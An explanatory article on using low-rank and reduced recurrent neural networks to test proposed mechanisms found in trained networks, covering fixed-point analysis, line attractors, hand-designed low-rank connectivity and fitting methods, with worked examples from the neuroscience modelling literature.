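# Low-rank and reduced recurrent networks as tests of proposed mechanisms

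## Recurrent networks, fixed points and what a sufficiency test claims

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed their output back to one another. Its activity therefore depends on its activity just before, which lets it hold information over time. Engineers have used such networks for text and other sequences. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits, partly because they can inspect every unit and connection in the model, which they cannot do in an animal.

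Researchers can inspect a trained network without understanding how it works. A training algorithm adjusts the connections until the errors on a task become small, and Sussillo and Barak (2012) pointed out in *Opening the Black Box* that this specifies what function the network should perform but not how. Researchers usually try to find out how in two steps. First, they look for landmarks in the network's dynamics, mostly states at which activity does not change, and use the arrangement of these landmarks to propose a mechanism, meaning the causal organisation of states, dynamics and connections by which the network turns its inputs into its outputs. Then they build a system that has only the proposed mechanism and check whether it does the task. This second step is a sufficiency test. The trained network is called the original network, and the simpler system is called a reduced network.

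Many of these stand-ins are low-rank networks, whose connections follow a few simple patterns. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of research on neural populations, presents them as models that make the link between connections and the geometry of activity more explicit.

### The rate equation

Most of the networks in this literature obey some version of one equation. Unit i has an activation xᵢ, which changes as

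dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + Σₛ Iᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ uₛ(t)

with time in multiples of the unit's own time constant. The first term pulls the activation back towards zero. In the second, φ turns each unit's activation into a firing rate, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The usual choice for φ is the hyperbolic tangent, which is steep near zero and flat at both ends, so a unit far from zero barely responds to further input. In the last term uₛ(t) is an input signal and I⁽ˢ⁾ is its input vector, a list of N weights (one per unit) that sets how strongly the signal drives each unit. The output is a weighted sum of the firing rates, z = Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ), and the map from activity to output is the readout.

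The N activations at one moment are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional state space, and this point moves as the network runs. For a given input, the rate equation assigns a velocity F(x) to every point x, and these velocities together are the flow. The flow determines everything the network will do from a given state, but nobody can visualize it directly in a thousand dimensions, so researchers look for landmarks such as fixed points.

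Networks that read text update their state x in discrete steps, one per word or word fragment, by a rule xₜ₊₁ = G(xₜ, uₜ). The change per step, G(x, u) − x, takes the place of the velocity.

### The tasks

A few small tasks recur in these papers. In the pulse-memory task, which the papers mostly call the flip-flop task, each of several input channels is silent except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse in its own channel, regardless of the other channels. Sussillo and Barak used three channels, so the network must store 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) used two channels in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*.

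The context-dependent decision task has two noisy signals, each fluctuating around a positive or a negative mean, and a cue. The network must report the sign of the cued signal's mean and ignore the other signal. It needs four input vectors, two for the signals and two for the cues, and one readout. Both signals arrive on every trial, each through its own fixed input vector, and the signal that is irrelevant on one trial may be relevant on the next, so training cannot solve the task by cutting one of them off.

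In the original task, macaques watched moving coloured dots and reported either the main direction or the main colour with an eye movement. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) models a version for rats, in which low or high tones come from a left or right speaker and the cue determines whether side or pitch matters.

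In delayed match-to-sample, the network receives two stimuli separated by a delay, each of type A or type B. Its output must be positive if the two are the same type and negative if they differ, so the effect of the second stimulus has to depend on the first. In a related task, delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must report which was larger.

### Fixed points and slow points

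A fixed point is a state x* where the arrow has zero length, F(x*) = 0, under constant input. If activity that starts nearby returns to the fixed point, it is stable and is called an attractor. If activity moves away in every direction, the fixed point is a repeller. At a saddle, activity approaches along most directions and leaves along one or a few. Saddles matter for computation because activity from a large region can move towards the saddle and then leave on one side or the other, towards different attractors.

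Attractors are easy to find, since it is enough to run the network and wait. Running the equations backwards finds repellers. Neither method finds saddles, and this was the gap that Sussillo and Barak filled. They defined

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed, and had a standard optimiser change x until q stopped falling. Where q reaches zero, x is a fixed point of whatever kind. The function has many valleys, so they started the search many times, from states that the network had visited while doing its task.

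Their two-dimensional example is the system dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂, which has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). Trajectories pass near the saddle and veer off, so watching them suggests that something is there but doesn't show where. Descending q from points on those trajectories leads to the saddle.

The search often stops at a slow point, a state where q is small but not zero and which changes very little per time step. Like fixed points, slow points are useful because a linear approximation describes the dynamics well near them, provided the leftover drift F(x) is small compared with the linear term. Because a trial lasts a limited time, a state that hardly moves during the trial can store information as well as one that never moves.

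How small q must be is a matter of choice. Sussillo and Barak accepted slow points with q up to 10⁻⁴ in one analysis. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, required q below 10⁻⁸ and reported similar results with other thresholds. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) required q below 10⁻¹⁰. These thresholds are not directly comparable, because one definition of q includes a factor of ½, another divides by the number of units, and the third does neither. The 2026 study also used only six starting points for each rhythm, while *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000. The resulting lists include only the fixed points that each search reached.

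A list of fixed points also applies to only one particular input. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. Each fixed point that explained an oscillation existed only while the input for that frequency was on.

### Stability and memory time

The Jacobian gives the linear approximation around a fixed point. If δx is a small displacement of the state and δu a small change of input, the displacement evolves as

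d(δx)/dt ≈ A δx + B δu

Each entry Aᵢⱼ of the recurrent Jacobian is the rate at which the velocity of unit i changes with xⱼ. For the rate equation this is Wᵢⱼ φ′(xⱼ), with 1 subtracted when i = j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The slope depends on where each unit sits on its response curve, so the same connections give different Jacobians at different fixed points. For the rate equation, the columns of the input Jacobian B are the input vectors.

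A displacement along an eigenvector of A keeps its direction and grows or shrinks as e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add a rotation. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all displacements die out and the fixed point is stable; a single eigenvalue with a positive real part makes it unstable. In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues at the saddle are about 0.37 and −1.37, so activity moves away from the saddle along one eigenvector and toward it along the other. Both eigenvalues are −1 at each attractor.

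The real part also sets a memory time, 1/|Re λ|. A displacement along a direction with λ = −1 decays as fast as it would in a single unconnected unit, and one along a direction with λ = −0.01 lasts a hundred times longer. In a network that updates in discrete steps, each step multiplies the displacement by λ, so the border between stable and unstable is |λ| = 1 and the memory time is |1/ln|λ||. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory time of about one and a half steps, 0.99 about a hundred and 0.999 about a thousand.

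Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this formula to a network that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The slowest direction had a memory time of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100, while the average review had about 175 words. Only a few directions in the state space could therefore carry information from the start of a review to its end.

Searching for slow states and then analyzing their Jacobians is now routine. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the practice of treating trained recurrent networks as dynamical systems to Sussillo and Barak.

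### Point attractors and line attractors

A point attractor is a stable fixed point with no other stable points nearby. A set of them can store one of several discrete items. Sussillo and Barak found this arrangement in a 1,000-unit network they had trained on the three-channel pulse-memory task. Their search from 600 starting states found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of stored signs, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction.

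They varied the size of one input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1 to test whether the saddles were involved in switching. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other memory state. Two other fixed points, each with four unstable directions, had no obvious function.

A network can store a continuously varying quantity with a line attractor, which is a line of nearly fixed states to which activity returns after being pushed off it. The position along the line represents the quantity. At these states, the Jacobian has one zero eigenvalue, and all the others have negative real parts. When an input pushes the state, most of the push decays, leaving a shift along the line. If the input continues, the shifts add up, so the position holds a running total. The network needs such a total in the context-dependent decision task, where it must add up the evidence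 for one signal.

The lasting effect of an input depends on a vector s, the left eigenvector of A with eigenvalue zero. Zhang and colleagues follow earlier work in calling s the selection vector. An input along I causes a lasting shift proportional to the dot product I·s. An input perpendicular to s moves the network temporarily but causes no lasting shift along the line, even if the temporary response is large.

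An exact line attractor requires an eigenvalue of exactly zero at every point of the line. Training rarely achieves this and instead produces a row of slow points. Sussillo and Barak showed the two-dimensional version in a network of 100 units that had to output the average of the last two input pulses, and therefore store two numbers. The slow points formed a sheet, with two eigenvalues near zero at each point. When they ran the network from these points for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted slowly along the sheet towards or away from two true fixed points. An ordinary trial lasted about 30 seconds, and over that time the sheet was effectively a plane of fixed points.

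### Rank, and why it limits the dimension of the dynamics

The outer product m nᵀ of two vectors is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is mᵢnⱼ. Every column is a multiple of m and every row a multiple of n. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, and low-rank connectivity means that this number is far below the number of units:

W = (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾ n⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ, with r running from 1 to R

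The singular value decomposition finds such a sum for any matrix. It chooses the vectors so that all those on the left are perpendicular to one another, and likewise all those on the right, and it orders the terms by size. Here is a connectivity matrix for three units:

```
| 2.1  1.9   0 |         | 1  1  0 |         | 0  0  0 |           |  1 -1  0 |
|  0    0    1 |  =  2 × | 0  0  0 |  +  1 × | 0  0  1 |  +  0.1 × |  0  0  0 |
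| 1.9  2.1   0 |         | 1  1  0 |         | 0  0  0 |           | -1  1  0 |
```

Each matrix on the right is one outer product; the first is that of (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). When all the vectors are rescaled to length one, the coefficients become the singular values, 4, 1 and 0.2. The matrix has rank three but is close to rank two, because dropping the last term changes no entry by more than 0.1. Dropping the middle term too would set the second row to zero, removing unit 2's only connection from the rest of the network. Whether that damages the task depends on what unit 2 does, which cannot be determined from the singular values.

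Now let the first term alone be the connectivity of a three-unit network without input. In the notation above, m = (1, 0, 1) and n = (6, 6, 0), since the factor 1/N is one third. The rate equation becomes

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2φ(x₁) + 2φ(x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂

dx₃/dt = −x₃ + 2φ(x₁) + 2φ(x₂)

Unit 2 decays to zero, and so does the difference between x₁ and x₃, because units 1 and 3 receive the same drive. The remaining activity is described by the common value of x₁ and x₃, which is its coordinate along m. This is the latent variable κ, and with φ = tanh it obeys dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ. The fixed points are κ = 0, which is unstable, and κ ≈ ±1.9, which are stable. A line showing these three points and the direction of movement between them completely describes the long-run behaviour. The network can store one bit because it has two stable states.

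The same argument works for any number of units. Whatever the firing rates are, the recurrent drive is a weighted sum of the vectors m⁽¹⁾ to m⁽ᴿ⁾. Any part of the state outside their span gets no drive, so only the −x term acts on it, and it decays as e^(−t). The network settles into an R-dimensional space, with one κ for each m. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact equations for the κs, which hold at any network size and for any choice of vectors. Each input adds its input vector to the space as one more direction.

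Without input, the flow lies on a line for R = 1 and in a plane for R = 2. This dimension limits what the network can do. Activity on a line cannot circle back, so a rank-one network without input cannot keep oscillating, whereas a rank-two network can. The dimension limits the shape of the flow much less. Beiran and colleagues proved that a rank-R network with enough distinct populations of units can approximate practically any R-dimensional system arbitrarily closely.

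### Four ways to make a reduced network

Researchers can choose the vectors m and n by hand to give the network the dynamics they want, as Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) did for four tasks in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*. They can train a low-rank network to reproduce the original network's recorded activity, using the method from *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022). They can truncate the original, keeping only the largest singular components of its trained weights or, as Schuessler and colleagues did, of the change training made to those weights. Or they can replace the nonlinear network with a linear model and a readout, using either the Jacobians A and B from the original's fixed points or a newly trained linear model.

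### Four claims

When a reduced network does the task, researchers may make any of several claims, and the word "sufficient" can refer to more than one of them.

The weakest claim is that the mechanism can do the task. This can be true even if there is no original network. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic built networks that worked and made this kind of claim, writing that rank-two structures are "already sufficient" for complex context-dependent tasks.

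Another claim is that the reduced network reproduces the original's activity. The usual measure is the share of variance in the original's trajectories that the reduced network captures. Valente and colleagues also used "sufficient" in this sense, for rank-one networks that reproduced the trajectories of full-rank ones. A reduced network might solve the task through states quite unlike the original's, or it might follow the original closely overall but miss a small component that the readout depends on, and so fail the task. Valente and colleagues therefore tested both activity and task performance, by fitting the activity, then attaching the original's readout and scoring the answers. Some comparisons also include fixed points. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring dynamics from activity, produced a fitted model whose fixed points closely matched those of the network that generated the data.

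The claim that the original network uses the mechanism is causal. It means that, on ordinary trials, these states and connections turn the network's inputs into its outputs. Since a mechanism includes connections, this is a stronger claim than that two networks behave alike. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) constructed two linear rank-one networks with different connection vectors but identical activity and output, even with noise in the input. The networks diverged only once training resumed. Researchers usually support a claim that a network uses a mechanism with an intervention, a deliberate change to the original network's activity, units or weights. Valente and colleagues silenced groups of units in a full-rank network, saw the errors they had predicted, and wrote that the network "relies on" the mechanism they had identified.

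The last claim is that the original network could not do the task without the mechanism. This can be false even if the network uses the mechanism, because it may have another that would also work. For example, some pairs of memory states in Sussillo and Barak's pulse-memory network had more than one saddle between them, so a transition that normally passes one saddle might still succeed past another if someone removed the first. The claim also applies only to the network in question. If one trained network would fail without its line attractor, it doesn't follow that every network needs one for the same task.

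## Building a low-rank network by hand from a proposed mechanism

A researcher who suspects that a trained network stores one bit in two attractors can test the idea by building a network by hand, with connections that should produce two attractors, and running it on the task. Because the researcher chose each weight for a stated reason, the network can't be solving the task through some other mechanism that training introduced.

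The designer first specifies how many fixed points the network should have under each constant input, which of them should be stable, and where each input should send the activity. This specification determines the rank, since the network needs at least as many latent variables as the flow between those points has dimensions. The designer then chooses the overlaps between vectors, where an overlap is the dot product of two vectors divided by N. The overlap of n with m sets how strongly activity along m feeds back on itself, the overlap of n with an input vector sets how far that input moves κ, and the overlap of m with the readout vector determines whether the output reflects κ. Finally, the designer simulates all N units on the task, searches the finished network for fixed points, and compares them with the original specification. This check catches mistakes even in designs that look obviously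 right.

### One latent variable

With rank-one connectivity W = (1/N) m nᵀ and no input, the rate equation for unit i becomes

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + mᵢ · (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

Only activity along m survives, so after a few time constants xᵢ = κmᵢ. Substituting this and dividing by mᵢ leaves one equation in place of N:

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(κmⱼ)

The simplest choice is to make every entry of m either +1 or −1 and to set n = ρm. Because tanh(−κ) = −tanh κ, the signs cancel and each term of the sum equals ρ tanh κ. The equation is then

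dκ/dt = −κ + ρ tanh κ

Here ρ is the overlap mᵀn/N, which is the strength of the feedback. The three-unit example in the previous section had the same equation, with ρ = 2.

Fixed points lie where κ = ρ tanh κ. Zero is always a fixed point, and the slope of −κ + ρ tanh κ there is ρ − 1. If ρ is 1 or less, the feedback ρ tanh κ is weaker than the decay at every positive κ, so zero is the only fixed point and activity returns to it. If ρ is greater than 1, the feedback exceeds the decay near zero. But the feedback cannot grow beyond ρ, so the decay equals it at exactly one positive value of κ and, by symmetry, one negative value. These two fixed points are stable, and zero is now unstable.

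| ρ | Stable fixed points | Slope there | Slope at κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.1 | ±0.553 | −0.18 | +0.1 |
| 2 | ±1.915 | −0.83 | +1 |

At ρ = 2, a small displacement from either stable state along m shrinks at a rate of 0.83 per time constant.

This network can do a one-channel version of the pulse-memory task if it gets an input and a readout. Let the input vector be m and the readout vector m/N. The output is then tanh κ, which is about ±0.96 in the two stable states, and the input simply adds to the flow:

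dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ + u(t)

Suppose the network holds −1 and a positive input arrives. A weak steady input shifts the negative state slightly. At u ≈ 0.533 the negative state merges with the unstable one and both disappear, so any stronger steady input drives κ to the positive side. A pulse must also last long enough to carry κ past zero, which takes about three time constants for a pulse of height 1. After a shorter pulse, κ falls back and the network keeps the wrong sign. The designer can fix this by increasing the magnitude of the input vector.

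### Why the finished network needs checking

Storing two bits seems to require only two copies of the one-bit design. The copies use perpendicular vectors m⁽¹⁾ and m⁽²⁾ with entries ±1, with n⁽¹⁾ = 2m⁽¹⁾ and n⁽²⁾ = 2m⁽²⁾. Each pair alone makes a one-bit memory, so one would expect four attractors, one for each combination of signs of κ₁ and κ₂.

The network has four attractors, but they are in the wrong places. The activation is ±(κ₁ + κ₂) in the half of the units whose two entries agree, and ±(κ₁ − κ₂) in the other half. The sum κ₁ + κ₂ and the difference κ₁ − κ₂ each follow the ρ = 2 equation separately. Both settle at ±1.915, so the attractors are at (±1.915, 0) and (0, ±1.915). The intended positions, near (±0.96, ±0.96), are saddles. With readouts along m⁽¹⁾ and m⁽²⁾, one of the two outputs is zero in every memory state, so the network fails the task.

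The network stores both bits with the same recurrent connections if its inputs and readouts lie along m⁽¹⁾ + m⁽²⁾ and m⁽¹⁾ − m⁽²⁾. A design can therefore fail because the designer implemented a good mechanism badly, which makes failure harder to interpret than success.

### Adding random connections

Real circuits and trained networks are not purely low-rank. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic therefore studied networks with

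W = gχ + (1/N) m nᵀ

where the entries of χ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/N, and g sets their strength. They treated the structured part as known and the random part as unknown except for its statistics.

In a large network, the eigenvalues from the random part of W fill a disc of radius g in the complex plane, and the structured part separately adds a single eigenvalue at the overlap mᵀn/N. The silent state, in which all activations are zero, is stable only while both g and the overlap are below 1. If the overlap exceeds 1 and g is small, the network has two steady states with opposite values of κ, as before. If g is large and the overlap is small, activity fluctuates chaotically and κ averages to zero. When both are large and comparable, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that activity fluctuates chaotically while κ stays near one of two opposite values, so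 the network can still store one bit.

Random connections also weaken the memory well before chaos sets in. Suppose the entries of m and n are Gaussian with mean zero, and those of m have variance 1. At the non-zero steady states, the theory then gives

ρ⟨φ′⟩ = 1 and Δ = g²⟨φ²⟩ + κ²

where angle brackets mean an average over units and Δ is the variance of their activations. The first condition fixes how flat the average response must be, and this fixes Δ. The random connections use up part of that variance, so κ must shrink as g grows.

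### Four tasks

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this theory to choose connections for four tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, the network must respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B. They drew the input vectors Iᴬ and Iᴮ and the readout w at random, so that in a large network all three are nearly perpendicular, and set m = w and n = Iᴬ. Stimulus A overlaps with n, so it produces activity along m, which is also the readout direction. Stimulus B produces activity only along Iᴮ, which is nearly perpendicular to w, so it produces almost no output. They acknowledge that this task does not require a recurrent network, but the designs for the other three tasks build on this one.

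The second task is to respond only if the mean of a noisy signal exceeds a threshold. The network uses m = w + 2y and n = I + 2y, where y is another random vector. The shared term 2y gives m and n an overlap of 4, enough for two stable states at rest. The network starts in the lower state. A signal above about 0.5 eliminates that state, so activity jumps to the upper one by the same switching mechanism as in the one-bit memory.

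To average out noise, the detector should respond slowly, but it does so only when the overlap is close to the critical value at which the two states first appear. The overlap also sets the threshold, which shrinks towards zero as the overlap approaches that value. With the threshold at 0.5, the network averages over only about the time constant of a single unit.

In the third task, a cue determines whether A or B is the stimulus that calls for a response. In the fourth, two noisy signals arrive together and the network must respond if the cued one has a mean above the threshold. That makes it a close relative of the context-dependent decision task, although the network reports whether the signal passes a threshold and not its sign. One rank-two design handles both tasks:

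m⁽¹⁾ = yᴬ + a cᴬ + b w,  n⁽¹⁾ = Iᴬ + a′ cᴬ + b′ w

m⁽²⁾ = yᴮ + a cᴮ + b w,  n⁽²⁾ = Iᴮ + a′ cᴮ + b′ w

Here cᴬ and cᴮ are the input vectors of the two cue channels, and yᴬ and yᴮ are random vectors that keep m⁽¹⁾ and m⁽²⁾ distinct. Each part has a job. The terms Iᴬ and Iᴮ let each signal drive its own latent variable, and the terms in w make both latent variables visible to the single readout. The cue terms provide the overlap that creates two stable states, and they also let the cues act on them. At a steady state,

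κ₁ = ⟨φ′⟩ [a a′ κ₁ + b b′ (κ₁ + κ₂) + σ² sᴬ + a′ γᴬ]

where sᴬ is the strength of signal A, σ² the variance of the entries of Iᴬ, and γᴬ the strength of the input along cᴬ. The cue enters as an offset added to the signal. When A is irrelevant, γᴬ is −0.18, and signal A can no longer push the network out of the lower state. When A is relevant, γᴬ is +0.08, and it can. Signal B and κ₂ follow the mirror image of this equation.

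The slow dynamics needed for averaging require almost no extra design. If b and b′ were zero, feedback would be equally strong in every direction in the plane of κ₁ and κ₂, and the steady states would form a ring, which is a closed line attractor. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used a = 3, a′ = 1.38, b = 0.6 and b′ = 1. This makes the feedback strength 5.34 along the direction κ₁ = κ₂ and 4.14 along κ₁ = −κ₂, so only two stable states remain, one for each answer. The rest of the ring becomes a band of slow points. On the way to a response, activity moves slowly along one side of the ring in one context and along the other side in the other, adding up evidence.

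The result shows that two latent variables and a fixed readout are enough for this kind of context-dependent integration, but not that trained networks use a ring. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic report that in networks trained on the original macaque task, details of the training protocol determined whether a ring or two separate line attractors emerged, and they expect that other solutions exist.

### What several populations add

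In these designs, each unit's entries in m, n and the input vectors are drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. Beiran and colleagues showed that such a network has at most one pair of stable fixed points, whatever its rank. The two-bit network above has four attractors because its entries are not Gaussian. Its units form four clusters, one for each combination of +1 and −1. Gaussian entries with the same overlaps would give a ring instead, so the overlaps alone do not determine the dynamics.

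Beiran and colleagues called each cluster a population and gave each its own Gaussian distribution. For a large network whose populations have mean zero, the equation without input becomes

dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + Σₗ Eᵣₗ κₗ, with Eᵣₗ = Σₚ αₚ Gₚ σᵣₗ⁽ᵖ⁾

Population p contains a share αₚ of the units, and σᵣₗ⁽ᵖ⁾ is the covariance of n⁽ʳ⁾ and m⁽ˡ⁾ within it. The gain Gₚ is the average slope of φ across the population's units, and it depends on the current activity and input. These gains are the only source of nonlinearity in the equation.

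With one population, a single gain multiplies every coupling, so an input that lowers the gain weakens all the couplings together. With two populations, an input can lower one gain without changing the other. This gain modulation effectively rewires the network while the input lasts.

Suppose half of the units pass signal A to κ, the other half pass signal B, and the cue for A pushes the B units away from zero, some to +2 and some to −2. If these signs are unrelated to n, the cue does not move κ directly. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only about 0.07 at ±2, so signal B's effect on κ falls by a factor of about 14 without any change in the connections. In a summary of the research group's work on low-rank networks, Valente relates this design to selective attention, and researchers have since looked for the same arrangement in trained networks. The design differs from the rank-two design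 of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, in which the cue shifts a threshold. The two designs can give the same answers, but silencing one group of units would affect them differently.

Further populations allow more stable states and more complicated flows, up to the approximation theorem mentioned earlier. The proof rests on a resemblance. Written out with a constant input, the recurrent term for each latent variable is

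(1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ φ(Σₗ mⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ κₗ + Iⱼ)

This is the formula for a feedforward network with one hidden layer. The values of κ are its inputs, the entries of m are the weights into the hidden units, the constant input supplies their thresholds, and the entries of n are the output weights. Mathematicians had already proved that such a network can approximate very general functions if it has enough hidden units, and Beiran and colleagues applied this result to low-rank networks. The result holds on any finite region if the target flow is bounded and piecewise continuous and φ is not a polynomial. A second version covers all values of κ if φ is bounded and monotonic and the target flow decays like −κ far from the origin.

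The theorem guarantees that a designer can build a low-rank network with almost any proposed arrangement of fixed points, including wrong ones, so the existence of such a network is not by itself informative. A sufficiency test must still establish whether the resulting flow does the task, and how few populations and tuned parameters it needs. The theorem gives no useful upper bound on either number.

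### Starting from a target flow

When the wanted flow is too complicated for a designer to find the overlaps with pencil and paper, regression can find the connections. The approach goes back to the Neural Engineering Framework, which Eliasmith and Anderson set out in their 2003 book *Neural Engineering*. The designer writes down the target flow F(κ), chooses the entries of m and a constant input bⱼ for each unit, and then looks for the n that satisfies

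(1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(mⱼ · κ + bⱼ) ≈ F(κ) + κ

at many sampled values of κ. Here mⱼ and nⱼ collect unit j's entries in all R vectors, and the added κ cancels the decay term. With m and b fixed, the unknown n enters linearly, so an ordinary least-squares calculation gives it in one step.

Pollock and Jazayeri (2020), in *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics*, specify more of the geometry in advance. The designer chooses the curve or surface in state space on which activity should lie, and the dynamics on and around it, then solves for connectivity that produces both. They used the method to build a working-memory network in which the stored value drifts and diffuses around a ring.

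Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) used the regression method in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*. They recorded neurons in the premotor cortex of two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green. Many neurons had complicated firing patterns that differed between neurons, but a statistical model fitted to the spikes explained these patterns with a single decision variable, to which each neuron was tuned in its own way. The dynamics of that variable resembled those of a classical decision model, in which two pools of excitatory neurons compete until one wins. In the plane of the two pools' activity, the classical model has an attractor for each choice and a saddle between them.

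The classical model fits the recorded dynamics but not the variety of tuning across the recorded neurons. All neurons within each of its two excitatory pools behave alike, so its excitatory neurons have only two kinds of tuning. Genkin and colleagues therefore built a rank-two network of 500 units to reproduce the classical model's flow. They treated each unit's two entries of m as a point and spaced these points evenly around a circle. They drew small constant inputs at random, sampled the target flow across a square region of the plane, and then found n by regression with a mild penalty on large weights. The network's flow matched the classical model's, and its units had diverse, nonlinear tuning to the decision variable, as the recorded neurons did.

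They meant the network to illustrate that identical dynamics can come with very different patterns of single-unit activity, and it does this well. The target flow came from the classical model with the evidence for the two choices equally balanced, and the regression used no recorded spikes. So the network's resemblance to the recordings shown beside it supports the idea that distributed connections could produce such activity, but doesn't show whether the connections in premotor cortex have rank two.

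Regression also controls the flow only where the designer sampled it. An unwanted attractor just outside the sampled region would not show up in the fitting error, so the designer needs to search these networks for fixed points too.

### How hand-built networks fail

The one-bit memory, with its two attractors, works for any ρ comfortably above 1, but a line attractor needs feedback that exactly cancels the decay. In a rank-one network with linear units, dκ/dt = (ρ − 1)κ, so a stored value lasts for about 1/|ρ − 1| time constants. An error of one per cent in ρ therefore limits the memory to about a hundred time constants, as the value decays towards zero or, if ρ is too large, grows without bound. With tanh units, even ρ = 1 does not give a true line attractor, because the feedback weakens as κ grows.

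Such errors arise in any finite network if the designer draws the entries of m and n at random. Their actual overlap then differs from its intended value by an amount of the order of 1/√N, so the memory time is of the order of √N time constants, or about 50 for 2,500 units. Rescaling n after the draw corrects one overlap, but a ring depends on several. The theory for infinitely large networks predicts a continuous ring of steady states, but every finite network that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic simulated with random connections settled at one of a few points on the ring, and which one depended on the particular connections. Activity still moved slowly along the ring before settling, which can be good enough for a short task.

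The context-dependent design shares some of this sensitivity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found larger finite-size errors in it than in the rank-one detector, and measured its performance in networks of 7,500 units. Making b small brings the dynamics closer to the ring, which also increases the errors. Very strong noise in the irrelevant signal can still trigger a response.

A designer who calculates stability from the low-rank part alone can also get it wrong when the network has random connections. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that, at the non-zero steady states, the leading eigenvalue of the complete network differed markedly from that of the structured part alone. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the random part. It had come from a correlation that arises within the network, because the random connections help determine where each unit sits on its response curve, and so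 how strongly the structured connections act through it. Trained networks may depart further from the theory, which assumes that the structure is independent of the random part, because learning starts from random weights and changes them.

Sparsity is a more manageable problem. Suppose someone deletes each connection of the ρ = 2 memory at random and keeps a fraction p. The average feedback falls to 2p, so losing half of the connections brings ρ down to 1 and the memory disappears. Multiplying the surviving weights by 1/p restores the average. The remaining irregularity acts like an additional random part with strength

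g = 2 √((1 − p)/(pN))

For 1,000 units that each keep a tenth of their connections, g is about 0.19, far too small to cause chaos. If they keep one connection in a hundred, which leaves ten inputs per unit, g is about 0.63 and the stored states are noticeably weaker. In both cases the weight matrix is no longer low-rank, but the low-rank description still roughly predicts what the network does. This agrees with work by Herbert and Ostojic, which Valente cites, showing that low-rank networks can become sparser and keep their useful properties.

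### Why few free parameters make a stricter test

A rank-R network has 2R numbers per unit in its connectivity vectors and one more per unit for each input, so a rank-one network of 1,000 units with one input has 3,000 adjustable numbers. If an optimiser sets all of them to reproduce a trained network's activity, a good match is partly due to the optimisation. The optimiser may have found a mechanism other than the proposed one that fits equally well, so someone must analyse the fitted network to learn which mechanism it uses.

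The one-bit design has a single free parameter, ρ. If the original network is a one-bit memory with attractors at κ ≈ ±1.9, matching them sets ρ to 2. The design then predicts a saddle at zero with exactly one unstable direction, a recovery rate of 0.83 along m at the attractors, and the loss of one attractor when a steady input along m exceeds 0.533. Measurements of the original network could contradict any of these predictions. The exact figures depend on the choice of ±1 entries, so a modest mismatch would be a reason to doubt that choice before doubting the mechanism.

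A small parameter count can make a design look more constrained than it is, though. The context-dependent network has only a few tuned numbers, but Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic set them one after another until the network did the task, and they note that many other settings would work. A designer can also discard several failed arrangements before publishing the one that works. For the premotor network, regression chose 1,000 entries of n, but it fitted them to a flow specified beforehand, so it could not adjust them to match the recordings.

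A strict design can also reveal a difference between two networks that do the same task equally well. Extending the one-bit memory to three channels, with a separate third of the units for each, gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, eight of them attractors. Sussillo and Barak's trained network had nearly the same count, with 26 fixed points and eight attractors, but two of the 26 had four unstable directions. A fixed point in a rank-three network can have at most three, so the trained network is not the rank-three design, even though it stores the same eight memories.

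## Fitting a low-rank network to a trained network's activity

A designer who builds a network by hand must start with a proposed mechanism, and the finished design may differ from the original, as the rank-three memory did. Fitting lets a researcher start without one. The researcher chooses the rank, an optimiser finds the connectivity, and the researcher then analyses the fitted network to learn how it works.

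### What to fit

The simplest approach is to train the low-rank network on the task itself, using the inputs and correct answers but no information about the original network. Success shows that rank R is enough for the task, but the low-rank network may use a different mechanism from the original. In the context-dependent decision task, for example, it might use the cues to shift a threshold or to change the gain of separate populations, regardless of which mechanism the original uses.

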